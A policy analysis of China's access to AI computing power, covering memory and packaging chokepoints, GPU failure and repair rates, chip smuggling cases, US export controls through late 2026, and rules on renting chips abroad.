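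Designers can also reduce the need for high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. A chip like the 950PR, whose memory sits further from the processor, needs fewer of the dense connections that an interposer provides. Some processors for running models use LPDDR alone, and others have memory bonded directly to them. Nvidia is reportedly considering as little as 192 GB of memory for its coming Rubin Ultra, down from the 1 TB it first planned. SK Hynix says some customers now accept shorter stacks. Making stacks of 8 dies instead of 12 gives 50% more stacks from the same number of dies.

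### What China can already package

Chinese companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. They have less experience with AI chips, but Huawei has shown that it can get them packaged without TSMC. It obtained TSMC dies and Samsung memory separately and shipped hundreds of thousands of accelerators. There is no public figure for how many it lost in packaging, and the one-fifth loss in the estimates above is Epoch AI's assumption.

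Packaging tools are also much easier to obtain than the machines in a leading-edge fab. The wires on an interposer are far coarser than the features of a modern processor, so a packaging plant does not need EUV. Epoch AI lists the tools for stacking and bonding dies, many of which also serve for HBM:

| Step | Main toolmakers | Restricted for China |
|---|---|---|
| Etching vertical holes | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's tools only |
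| Filling the holes with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Grinding wafers thin | Disco, Accretech | To a limited extent |
| Cutting wafers into dies | Disco, Panasonic and others | No |
| Holding and aligning wafers | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group and others | No |
| Bonding wafers or dies directly | EV Group, Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Inspecting the result | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

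Most steps have several tool suppliers, in different countries. China could import most of these tools legally in 2026, and it seems to be doing so. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Chinese companies are also developing substitutes. The toolmaker Naura presented a bonding machine in March 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* (2026) names Maxwell and U-Preseason as developers of equipment for assembling HBM.

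Governments could restrict more of these tools, but they would have to persuade Austria (home of EV Group) and Germany (home of SUSS MicroTec), as well as the Netherlands and Japan. The restrictions would also come late, as they did for immersion scanners.

Packaging could become a constraint for Huawei as its chips grow. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the 970, due in 2028, while SMIC's next process adds only about 20% to transistor density. The remaining 3.3-fold increase has to come mostly from larger dies or more dies in each package. Chinese packaging companies have not yet shown that they can build such packages in volume.

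### Failed packages and lost chips

A finished package is very hard to repair. The memory stacks sit on thousands of tiny solder joints surrounded by resin, so a technician can't easily swap a bad stack for a good one. In a 910C, one failed stack can mean discarding two processor dies and seven working stacks. The manufacturer may be able to sell the chip with less memory, but only if a customer wants it.

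If a fifth of all packages failed, Huawei had to assemble about 760,000 910Cs to get 610,000 good ones. The 150,000 failures used up about 1.2 million memory stacks, which would have gone into working chips if no packages had failed. Better packaging therefore lets a company that relies on stockpiled memory make more chips, just as a larger stockpile would.

Assembly losses increase with the number of parts in a package. If each part has a 98% chance of surviving assembly, 82% of packages with 10 parts will work, but only 60% of those with 25 parts will. Manufacturers test dies and memory stacks before assembly to avoid wasting good parts in a package with a bad one, but these tests cannot prevent damage during assembly.

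A memory stack that fails after the chip is installed is just as hard to replace, and data centres cannot easily strip dead chips for their memory. In the repair model, both r and s are close to zero for HBM. But a ban on HBM does not harm working chips, because they need nothing more from the memory maker.

### Whose bottleneck, whose chokepoint

HBM and packaging are both bottlenecks for Nvidia. Its suppliers want to sell to it and are expanding as fast as they can. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new plants through 2030. The HBM shortage could easily last more than two years because demand keeps growing too, but Nvidia can get more memory by paying for it. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes 52% of the world's HBM supply in 2026.

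Packaging is a greater vulnerability for the United States than for China. As long as processors made in Arizona go to Taiwan for packaging, a blockade of the island could leave American companies unable to finish them. TSMC plans to add packaging in Arizona, and Amkor and Intel could take some of the work. ASE would help less because it is also Taiwanese. After a sudden cut-off, American companies would probably need a year or two to rebuild even part of the lost capacity, and the damage in the meantime would be severe.

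For China, packaging is at most a bottleneck, since Huawei already has a working alternative and can buy most of the tools it needs to expand. HBM is a chokepoint, though probably a temporary one. Despite having money, government support and eager customers, CXMT still discards or reworks most of its HBM3E two years after the controls. Laila Khawaja of Gavekal Technologies, a research firm, told the Korea Times that the remaining technology gap between Chinese and foreign memory makers is "hard to close". But if CXMT's plans succeed, HBM will have been a chokepoint for about four years, whereas an EUV substitute is likely to take China more than a decade.

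This also explains an apparent disagreement about what holds China back. AEI calls processor fabrication the most consequential of China's three constraints and the hardest to replicate, while Epoch AI calls HBM the key bottleneck in Huawei's production. AEI mainly considers what China will find hardest to replace, and Epoch AI considers what limits Huawei today. Epoch AI expects that limit to shift. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese producers can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei does. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to shrink to 11 times in memory but grow to 9 times in computing power per gigabyte. If so, a government that controlled only HBM would lose much of its leverage.

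Scarcity makes HBM controls easier to sustain. SK Hynix had an operating margin of almost 80% in the third quarter of 2026 and can sell its memory elsewhere, so it gives up little by not selling to China. That could change if new factories ended the shortage. Samsung and SK Hynix also run some of their largest plants in China, so Beijing could put pressure on them.

How long the HBM chokepoint lasts depends partly on the lithography machines used to make DRAM dies before they are stacked. CXMT has no EUV scanners and says it prints the finest layers of its latest DRAM with quadruple patterning. If the final MATCH Act restricts immersion machines and servicing at CXMT's DRAM fabs, it could slow Chinese HBM more than further controls on packaging tools would.

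## Finished AI chips and how fast they wear out

Under a ban on sales, China's stock of AI chips shrinks only as old chips fail, and smuggled chips can replace some of them. Published data give a rough idea of how fast chips fail. The most quoted figure, a failure rate of 9% a year, is based on 54 days of a single training run at Meta and counts interruptions to the run rather than dead chips.

### Where the 9% comes from

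Meta trained its largest Llama 3 language model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. Scaled to a year, that gives

(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9.1%

Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* gives this 9% annual failure rate and triples it to about 27% over three years. If 9% of the surviving GPUs failed each year, the three-year figure would be 25%. The estimate depends more on which faults are counted. The table in the Llama 3 paper lists 48 more interruptions from other GPU problems, such as overheating and silent calculation errors, and including them raises the annual rate to 11%.

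These rates overstate GPU losses because not every fault destroys a GPU. In this kind of training, all the GPUs work in step, so a fault in one stops the whole run, which then restarts from its last saved state. A GPU that needs a reboot and a GPU that never works again each count as one interruption. Meta's software handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three required significant manual work by engineers.

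*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens to GPUs after a fault. It draws on 855 days of error logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. A reset or reboot clears many of the errors, although one recovery took 23 hours. When a row of memory cells goes bad, the GPU switches to a spare row. Delta's engineers replaced a GPU only if it repeatedly reported that it had run out of spare rows or failed to contain an error.

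One bad machine can also cause many interruptions. In a later training run at Meta, engineers traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted calculations to seven servers. Permanent losses in the Llama 3 run were therefore probably well below 9% a year. But the H100s were still fairly new, and older chips may fail more often.

### Failure data from 2025 and 2026

Meta published new figures in 2026. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job with about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, the usual number for H100s, the Llama 3 run had 3.8. The same assumption gives a yearly failure rate:

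1. Servers: 32,000 / 8 = 4,000.
2. Interruptions a day: 4 × 2.3 = 9.2.
3. Length of the record: 678 interruptions / 9.2 ≈ 74 days.
4. Faults: 50 in GPUs and 155 in their memory make 205, or 0.64% of the GPUs in 74 days.
5. Scaled to a year: about 3.2%.

Another 122 interruptions came from devices on the server's internal connections, some of them GPUs. Including all of these raises the rate to 5%.

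Salpekar and colleagues' other figure is much less favourable. They expect a cluster of 100,000 GPUs to have a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. If GPUs and their memory caused the same 30% of these failures as in the smaller job, the annual rate would be 8.8%, almost exactly the old figure. A cluster spread over several buildings has more network links that can fail, so the GPUs' share may be smaller. Still, the new data support an annual rate of roughly 3% to 9% before repairs. A fleet would take about seven years to halve at 9%, and more than 20 at 3%.

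Operators of smaller clusters may do worse. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failures at 2% to 5% a month, many of which needed repair by the vendor. That is 24% to 60% a year, but it covers hardware in general, and a failed cable or power supply is easy to replace. For a company that Nvidia will not serve, the need for vendor repair is more worrying than the failure rate.

### The claim that chips last one to three years

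Kshirsagar writes in *Lifespan of AI Chips* (2025) that technical analyses have converged on a useful life of one to three years. For physical wear, he relies on a quotation posted online by an investor, in which an unnamed Google architect supposedly said that a GPU in use 60% to 70% of the time survives one or two years, and three at most. Shilov, who reported the quotation, could not verify the speaker's identity but found the claim plausible because these chips run at 700 watts or more.

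Meta's data fit the claim poorly. If half of all GPUs failed within 18 months, at a steady rate, Meta would have lost about 1,080 in 54 days. It recorded 220 faults, many of them probably temporary. However, 54 days of data cannot rule out that GPUs fail rarely at first and then in large numbers. Over a longer period of more than two years, Delta's GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time, but its GPUs were used less heavily, with the older models busy only 40% to 51% of the time. Some GPUs do have short lives, such as those in the Titan supercomputer, which lasted 2.8 years on average.

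Companies that own AI chips usually spread the cost over five or six years in their accounts. This is weak evidence that the chips last that long, because a longer schedule raises reported profits. Kshirsagar mainly criticizes these schedules, and much of his argument is that chips become obsolete. Nvidia's GB200 runs models four to five times as fast as the H100, so a three-year-old chip may be unable to compete even if it works perfectly.

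Rental prices show this loss of value. An H100 once rented for more than $8 an hour. By 17 December 2025, the price was $2.10, and the older A100 rented for $1.35, according to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, so customers were still renting a five-year-old design, although some of the chips themselves must have been newer.

The Princeton post argues that such prices barely cover operating costs. Electricity is only a small part of those costs. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 700-watt chip uses 7 cents of power an hour, and perhaps twice that with cooling and the rest of the server. An operator with a limited power supply may still scrap working H100s, because newer chips would earn more from the same power.

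A Chinese company that cannot buy the newer chips has good reason to run an H100 until it breaks, because its alternatives are Huawei's chips, which are scarce, or whatever it can smuggle or rent abroad. Nvidia makes a related argument about the whole market, that chips move from training to running models and then to general scientific computing. Princeton CITP doubts that this can keep resale prices up, but resale prices matter less to a country under a ban than whether the chips still work.

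### Keeping chips running without Nvidia

Nvidia refuses to repair or support restricted products that reach China, but operators can do much of the upkeep themselves. They can reset or reboot a GPU, move its work to a spare, and take unreliable servers out of large jobs. Cui and colleagues estimate that covering failures in a large system takes 5% to 20% more GPUs than its jobs require.

Better software also reduces the training time lost to each fault. Salpekar and colleagues divide the GPUs in a training run into groups of thousands, so that a fault stops one group while the others continue. With nearly 100,000 GPUs, this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. Meta has published the method, so it is also available to Chinese engineers.

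China has independent shops that repair broken AI hardware. *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), an investigation by the hardware review outlet Gamers Nexus, found technicians who salvage components from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies specialised in repairing Nvidia's AI chips. One in Shenzhen handled up to 500 a month, and a repair typically cost 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800), less than a tenth of the roughly $30,000 price of a new H100. At 500 a month, a single company could handle all the yearly faults in a fleet of about 67,000 GPUs, even at the 9% annual fault rate.

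These shops probably cannot repair most GPUs with worn-out memory, because the memory stacks are sealed in the package with the processor. In Meta's 2026 data, memory caused three quarters of the GPU and memory faults. If permanent failures follow the same pattern, repair might lower the loss rate by about a quarter, and most of the dead GPUs would be useful only for parts.

### Smuggling as a substitute

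The largest smuggling case with published figures involves Super Micro, an American server maker. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a senior vice president and two others linked to the company. According to WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), the three men had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million of them went on to China. Prosecutors say the men forged documents and set out fake equipment for auditors to count. Super Micro faces no charges.

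Other cases are smaller. *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) describes four people who allegedly used a front company, Janford Realtor, to ship at least 50 H200s and several batches of H100s. *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* (Business Today) reports 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. The government is also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, but has not announced charges against it.

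Nobody knows the total, but the Super Micro case gives a sense of scale. At $30,000 each, $510 million would buy at most 17,000 H100s, about 2% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026. The full $2.5 billion would buy 83,000, or just under 10%. Several undiscovered schemes of that size would together be a serious source of supply.

Smuggling can replace worn-out chips much more easily than it can expand a fleet. Smuggling 17,000 chips over two years would offset a 9% annual loss in a fleet of about 94,000 GPUs, or a 3% annual loss in a fleet of 280,000. If even this many chips get past a ban, policymakers can hardly count on wear to shrink the target's stock.

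Most known routes run through other countries in Asia. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes several prosecutions that all involve companies that looked legitimate, stops in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. A CBS News investigation, relayed in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), also found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had resold or leased advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

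### US chip policy from 2022 to late 2026

American policy has tightened, loosened and partly tightened again:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | It tightens the technical limits and requires licences for more countries |
| January 2025 | It publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce that rule |
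| Later in 2025 | It allows sales of weaker chips in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | President Trump says approved Chinese customers may buy the H200 |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department begins to review H200 applications case by case |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops H200 shipments, and the US adds licence requirements for five countries |

The 2023 change closed a gap in the first rules. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that officials replaced the test of how fast a chip connects to other chips with a test of its performance density, or processing power relative to its size. A designer could no longer comply just by slowing the connection. Nvidia later designed the H20 to stay within the limits. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026) reports that the H200 is about six times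 as powerful as the H20.

The January 2026 rule replaced a presumption that officials would refuse H200 exports. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the rule's conditions. Sales may not reduce the supply for American customers, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. Buyers must follow screening procedures. The chips must also pass through the United States, where they are independently tested and the government collects a 25% tariff.

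Washington approved ten Chinese companies to buy H200s. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* puts the limit at 75,000 chips each. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts it at 100,000 each and adds that most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. Beijing at first agreed to large purchases but then held them back. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

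Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it was no longer shipping them but gave no reason. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for only 80,000 chips, far fewer than the 600,000 in Hong Kong. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those chips as sales, or one of the figures is wrong.

That same week, the US began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there would pass them on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes an exception for US-headquartered companies that report on their chips. After the CBS findings, officials will need to check who owns those companies. The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

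### Would more sales keep China dependent?

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that a ban hands the Chinese market to Huawei. Developers who write software for Nvidia's CUDA platform would have to rework it for another company's chips, so sales today make a later switch more expensive. As with ASML's scanners, sales also keep revenue and customers from Chinese competitors. Some US officials apparently accepted this argument. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that they expected H200 sales to slow China's push for chip independence while the newest chips stayed out of its reach.

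Researchers at CNAS answer that China will replace American chips anyway. If they are right, selling chips to China gives Chinese AI companies more computing power in the meantime but gains the United States little lasting influence.

Some good evidence supports Nvidia's side. Chinese companies want its chips, and in January 2026 three of them had Beijing's permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s. Huawei cannot meet domestic demand, and James mentions reports that the AI developer DeepSeek was short of Huawei chips. Nvidia dominated the Chinese market before the controls and has since lost almost all of it to domestic suppliers.

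The H200 episode is the best test so far, and it mostly supports CNAS. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the chips held in Hong Kong equalled roughly two thirds of Huawei's expected output for 2026. Beijing kept them out despite a shortage. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) quotes Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, who says that China had largely refused the chips even before Nvidia stopped shipping them. Chinese companies wanted to buy them, but the government was willing to give up computing power to protect its own industry. Regulators also considered allowing imports only for companies that bought Chinese accelerators too. Under that rule, H200 sales would not have taken customers away from Huawei.

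Nvidia's supporters could reply that Beijing learned from four years of controls not to rely on American supply, and that steady sales from the start would have worked better. The American conditions on sales may have added to Beijing's reluctance, since Chinese officials reportedly feared that someone could tamper with the chips on their way through the United States. But Huawei launched its first Ascend accelerators while China could still buy Nvidia's best products. Open sales may have limited demand for those accelerators, but they did not stop Huawei from developing them.

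Even if sales did keep China dependent, chips last too long to give the seller much leverage over a buyer who already has them. If the 600,000 H200s entered China and Washington then stopped all sales, about 370,000 would still be working five years later at a loss rate of 9% a year, or about 520,000 at 3%. Washington could threaten to withhold the next generation, but that would worry Beijing only if Huawei still had no comparable chip.

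## Cloud capacity and remote access

Chinese AI companies also rent time on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia. They send their data and collect the results over the internet.

Alibaba and ByteDance have trained some of their latest language models in Singapore and Malaysia on chips leased from non-Chinese operators, according to Jacobs in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. Most of the industry considered these leases legal. US rules stopped companies from selling the chips to China, but did not clearly stop them from renting the chips to Chinese customers. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for large leases of this kind.

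### Why renting differs from owning

In the model of stockpiles and substitutes, a cut-off does harm for T − P/u years. Nobody can store computing time, so the stockpile P is zero. The harm starts on the day the operator closes the account and lasts until the customer finds a replacement. Wear and repair do not matter to the customer, because the operator maintains the machines.

Reserving cloud capacity in advance is the closest a customer can come to stockpiling it. In early November 2026, Chinese companies expecting new restrictions contacted data centres abroad about reserving Nvidia capacity, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. A reservation protects a customer against rising prices and competing buyers, but not against a government that forbids the operator to deliver.

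The customer can, however, download a model it trained on the rented chips and run it on other hardware. A company that fears a cut-off therefore has a reason to train as much as possible beforehand, and closing its account only prevents it from training new models.

A cloud operator can close a customer's account and reopen it just as quickly. A government can therefore use rented access to set conditions, suspending it during a dispute and restoring it once the target complies. The operator also knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, but not necessarily what the customer is computing or who receives the results.

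The main weakness is that a refused customer can often switch to another provider. Cloud infrastructure is the least concentrated hardware step that Akimitsu measured. The Information reported that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese companies Nvidia chips outside China, and that many smaller providers in the United States, Europe and Asia would also serve them. If only one provider refuses a customer, T might be a matter of days.

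But nearly all these providers depend on Nvidia for chips, so as long as they want more, Washington can influence dozens of them through one supplier. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in May that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could already restrict foreign cloud services by attaching conditions to chip exports, but had not done so. In November, Nvidia said it would stop selling to companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese customers, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

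### Brown's ordering of leverage

Nicholas Brown, who co-wrote the estimate of China's immersion scanners, told ChinaTalk in October 2026 that the United States has the most leverage over chips that Chinese companies use remotely, less over chips they import, and the least over chips China makes itself.

| How China gets the computing power | What the US can still do | What China keeps after a cut-off |
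|---|---|---|
| Renting chips abroad | End access at any time | The models it has trained |
| Importing chips | Stop further sales | The models and the chips |
| Making its own chips | Very little, if the whole supply chain is Chinese | The models, the chips and the factories |

Brown adds that the US may have more control over rented chips on its own territory than over those abroad. It can give direct orders to an operator in Virginia, but in Malaysia it has to work through the chip supplier, the operator's American business interests or the Malaysian government.

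Some chips do not fit neatly into one row. Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia have bought Nvidia chips for their own data centres. Hundreds of thousands of restricted chips may have reached these subsidiaries, according to industry estimates relayed by Pao (2026) in *พวกดาต้าเซ็นเตอร์ในมาเลเซีย-สิงคโปร์ที่โยงใยกับจีน เดือดร้อนจากการที่สหรัฐฯคุมเข้มชิป GPU อินวิเดีย* (*Nvidia GPU crackdown hits China-linked Southeast Asia data centers*). No outside operator can close their accounts, but the host government could still seize the chips or cut off their power.

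If Washington is going to let China use a certain number of chips, Brown's ordering supports renting them out instead of selling them. Washington would lose control of the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong once they entered mainland China. If a non-Chinese company ran the same chips in Malaysia, the company could still switch them off years later.

The drawback is that Chinese developers benefit from the rented chips in the meantime. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs. The labs could only have rented or smuggled those chips. If a government holds leverage in reserve and never uses it, the leverage may be worth less than the models its rival trained in that time.

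### How much China rents

In the same October interview, ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria estimated that China had Chinese-designed chips at home equivalent to about a million H100s. He estimated that Chinese companies could remotely use the equivalent of almost another million in Thailand, Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. The United States had more than thirty million. Zakaria called everyone's numbers hazy, and his total for China seems to leave out the Nvidia chips that China has imported or smuggled.

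ChinaTalk has published several other estimates. In April 2026, Zakaria tried to count all the chips available to China, and his colleague Nick Corvino worked out how many the country's AI companies would need for their models. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives both results:

| Estimate | China's total, in H100 equivalents | Rented part |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026, from supply | 2.7 million | More than a third, or at least 0.9 million |
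| April 2026, from demand | 2.8 million | Not estimated |
| October 2026 | About 2 million, without imported chips | Nearly 1 million |
| November 2026 | About 6 million | 1.2 million, or about a fifth |

The 6 million figure is 1.2 million divided by a fifth. ChinaTalk's wording is ambiguous, and the 1.2 million could instead be all the computing power that China can use to train its most advanced models, with a third of it rented. In that case, China would rent only about 400,000 H100 equivalents and have about 2 million in total.

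On the more likely reading, the estimates of rented chips are fairly close, but the totals differ by a factor of three. New chips cannot explain most of that difference, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship only 880,000 H100 equivalents in 2026. ChinaTalk also changed its model between April and November. Corvino admits that his demand-side method involves more guesswork. Colleagues made all four estimates, so their agreement on rented chips is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be.

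The American figure is uncertain too. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* puts operational US capacity at roughly 1.4 million H100 equivalents at the beginning of 2026, and growth alone could hardly have raised that to 30 million by October. The lower figure may cover only data centres that researchers could identify. The higher one fits better with Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia alone will ship 23 million in 2026, though many of those will go to other countries.

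These differences affect how large the American lead appears. Thirty million is 15 times the October total for China but only five times the November total.

### Is renting out a chip an export?

Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that for nearly twenty years, cloud companies assumed that renting out computing power did not count as an export. BIS had advised that a provider of computing capacity ships no goods, software or technology to its customer. In October 2023, BIS extended its chip controls to companies anywhere in the world with Chinese parent companies, but it did not make clear whether the controls covered chips that someone else ran for such a company.

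Officials and lawmakers have since tried several ways to regulate remote access:

| Measure | Main content | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-identification proposal (January 2024) | US cloud providers would verify foreign customers and report large AI training runs | Not final when the administration changed in January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Worldwide licensing, with limits on renting to Chinese customers | Never enforced, formally rescinded in November 2026 |
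| Remote Access Security Act | BIS would gain authority over remote access | Passed by the House, not by the Senate |
| BIS rule on remote access | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| AI Overwatch Act | Limits on chip sales and remote access | Due to be part of the defence bill, not yet law |

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 to 22. It would amend the export control law to let BIS license remote access and punish violations. The bill lapses if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

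BIS went ahead without it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which means that it applies while officials still collect comments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for those. The rule works like this:

1. Add up the computing power that a foreign data centre provides to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that share work count together.
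2. Compare the sum with the threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's computing power.
3. If the sum is higher, anyone who knowingly supplies the data centre with advanced chips needs a licence. BIS decides case by case.
4. The supplier has to obtain evidence of how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation.
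5. An operator that later switches installed chips to such customers needs a licence itself.

Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one risk losing access to future chips.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, each with a TPP of 15,832, exceed the threshold. A cluster of 757 would need more than three years to do the work that 16,384 H100s did in Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run.

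The threshold would have covered the best-known individual case. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, reportedly gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in 32 server racks in Indonesia. The Indonesian operator bought them only after finding its Chinese customer, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation relayed in Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* (*The US is tightening the screws on China, and it will hurt*). At 2.592 million TPP a rack, the 32 racks total about 83 million TPP, or seven times the threshold.

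To replace a million rented H100s without a licence, Chinese companies would have to spread the chips over about 1,300 separate data centres. That would be useless for training one large model, but it could work for running many copies of a finished model, because each copy needs only a small cluster.

### Gaps and legal doubts

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company may still rent there. ChinaTalk expects officials to clarify this. Carnegie thinks Chinese companies have preferred to rent in other countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. If so, they may have less interest in using this gap, though that could change once Southeast Asia is closed to them.

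Operators can also serve Chinese customers without a licence if the chips run only commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos for users. The supplier must report the arrangement, and the system must not generate new content.

It is unclear whether BIS had the authority to impose the whole restriction. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS now also claims that the restriction has applied since 2023 to data centres where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act includes provisions against remote access, so it could give the restriction a firmer legal basis.

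Enforcement may be a bigger problem than the law. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which suggests that the agency enforcing it was not its main supporter. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November during a scandal over his links to a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over chip exports. He returned 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied Nvidia's board, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). ChinaTalk cited his return as a reason to doubt that the Commerce Department would enforce the rule.

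If it does, ChinaTalk estimates that the rule will add six months to the American lead in AI. At its 2026 production rate, Huawei would need about 16 months of its entire output to replace 1.2 million H100 equivalents.

### Customers behind other companies

The company that signs a cloud contract may not be the one that uses the chips. The signer could be a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company, a reseller of computing time, or a contractor that trains models for clients. An owner can also restructure a company so that its Chinese parent no longer appears in the obvious records.

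The November rule covers indirect access and requires checks on direct and indirect ownership. These checks are only as reliable as the company records they use, and a front company could fool a cloud provider as Sophgo apparently fooled TSMC.

A cloud provider has an advantage over a foundry or a chip seller because its customer keeps using its service. It can repeat its checks, ask why usage has suddenly grown, and suspend the account if the answers make no sense. Large customers are also harder to hide, since few companies have a plausible use for 10,000 accelerators, and an unfamiliar firm that wants that many deserves a closer look.

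Better data on the chips would help only partly. Eastland reports that Nvidia will require cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track where its processors are. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use. Both measures could reveal chips that have moved to China, but not who is using the chips that stayed elsewhere.

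### Objections to restricting access

Privacy is a reason to limit how much providers check, because a provider that inspected its customers' work could see trade secrets, medical records and other personal data. Customers' names, their owners and the number of chips they use are much less sensitive, and a provider needs most of this information for billing. The November rule relies mainly on such records, but the exemption for recommender systems also requires someone to establish what the customer's software does. If a government asks for more information about the work itself, the privacy objection becomes stronger and honest customers have more reason to look for another provider.

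The lost business seems manageable so far. After the rule came out, Asian data centres tried to resell spare capacity to American buyers, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The hourly price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, fell 7% between the end of October and late November, from $7.72 to $7.19. It was still 58% higher than a year earlier and had begun to fall before the rule came out.

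By TPP, a B300 equals about 3.4 H100s. At $7.19 an hour per B300, renting out a million H100 equivalents would bring in about $18 billion a year. If operators could rent them all to other customers at 7% below the October price, they would lose only about $1.4 billion of that revenue. The losses would be much larger if worldwide demand weakened. Most analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* expect Malaysia to suffer most, because it has gained most from the region's data-centre boom.

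Restrictions might also push customers to providers outside American reach, but for now few such providers have enough good chips. Moving from Malaysia to Europe doesn't help a Chinese customer, since the rule applies worldwide, and BIS says it may act against countries that tolerate evasion. A provider with Huawei chips could ignore the rule, but Huawei cannot yet meet demand in China. This objection will be stronger if Huawei starts to export accelerators in large numbers.

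China might also build more capacity of its own. This objection is weaker here than for lithography machines, because Huawei's output is limited more by memory supply than by demand. Losing rented chips could still make Beijing more willing to accept the H200s in Hong Kong. Those would replace about half of the lost computing power, and nobody outside China could switch them off.

### What cloud access is good for

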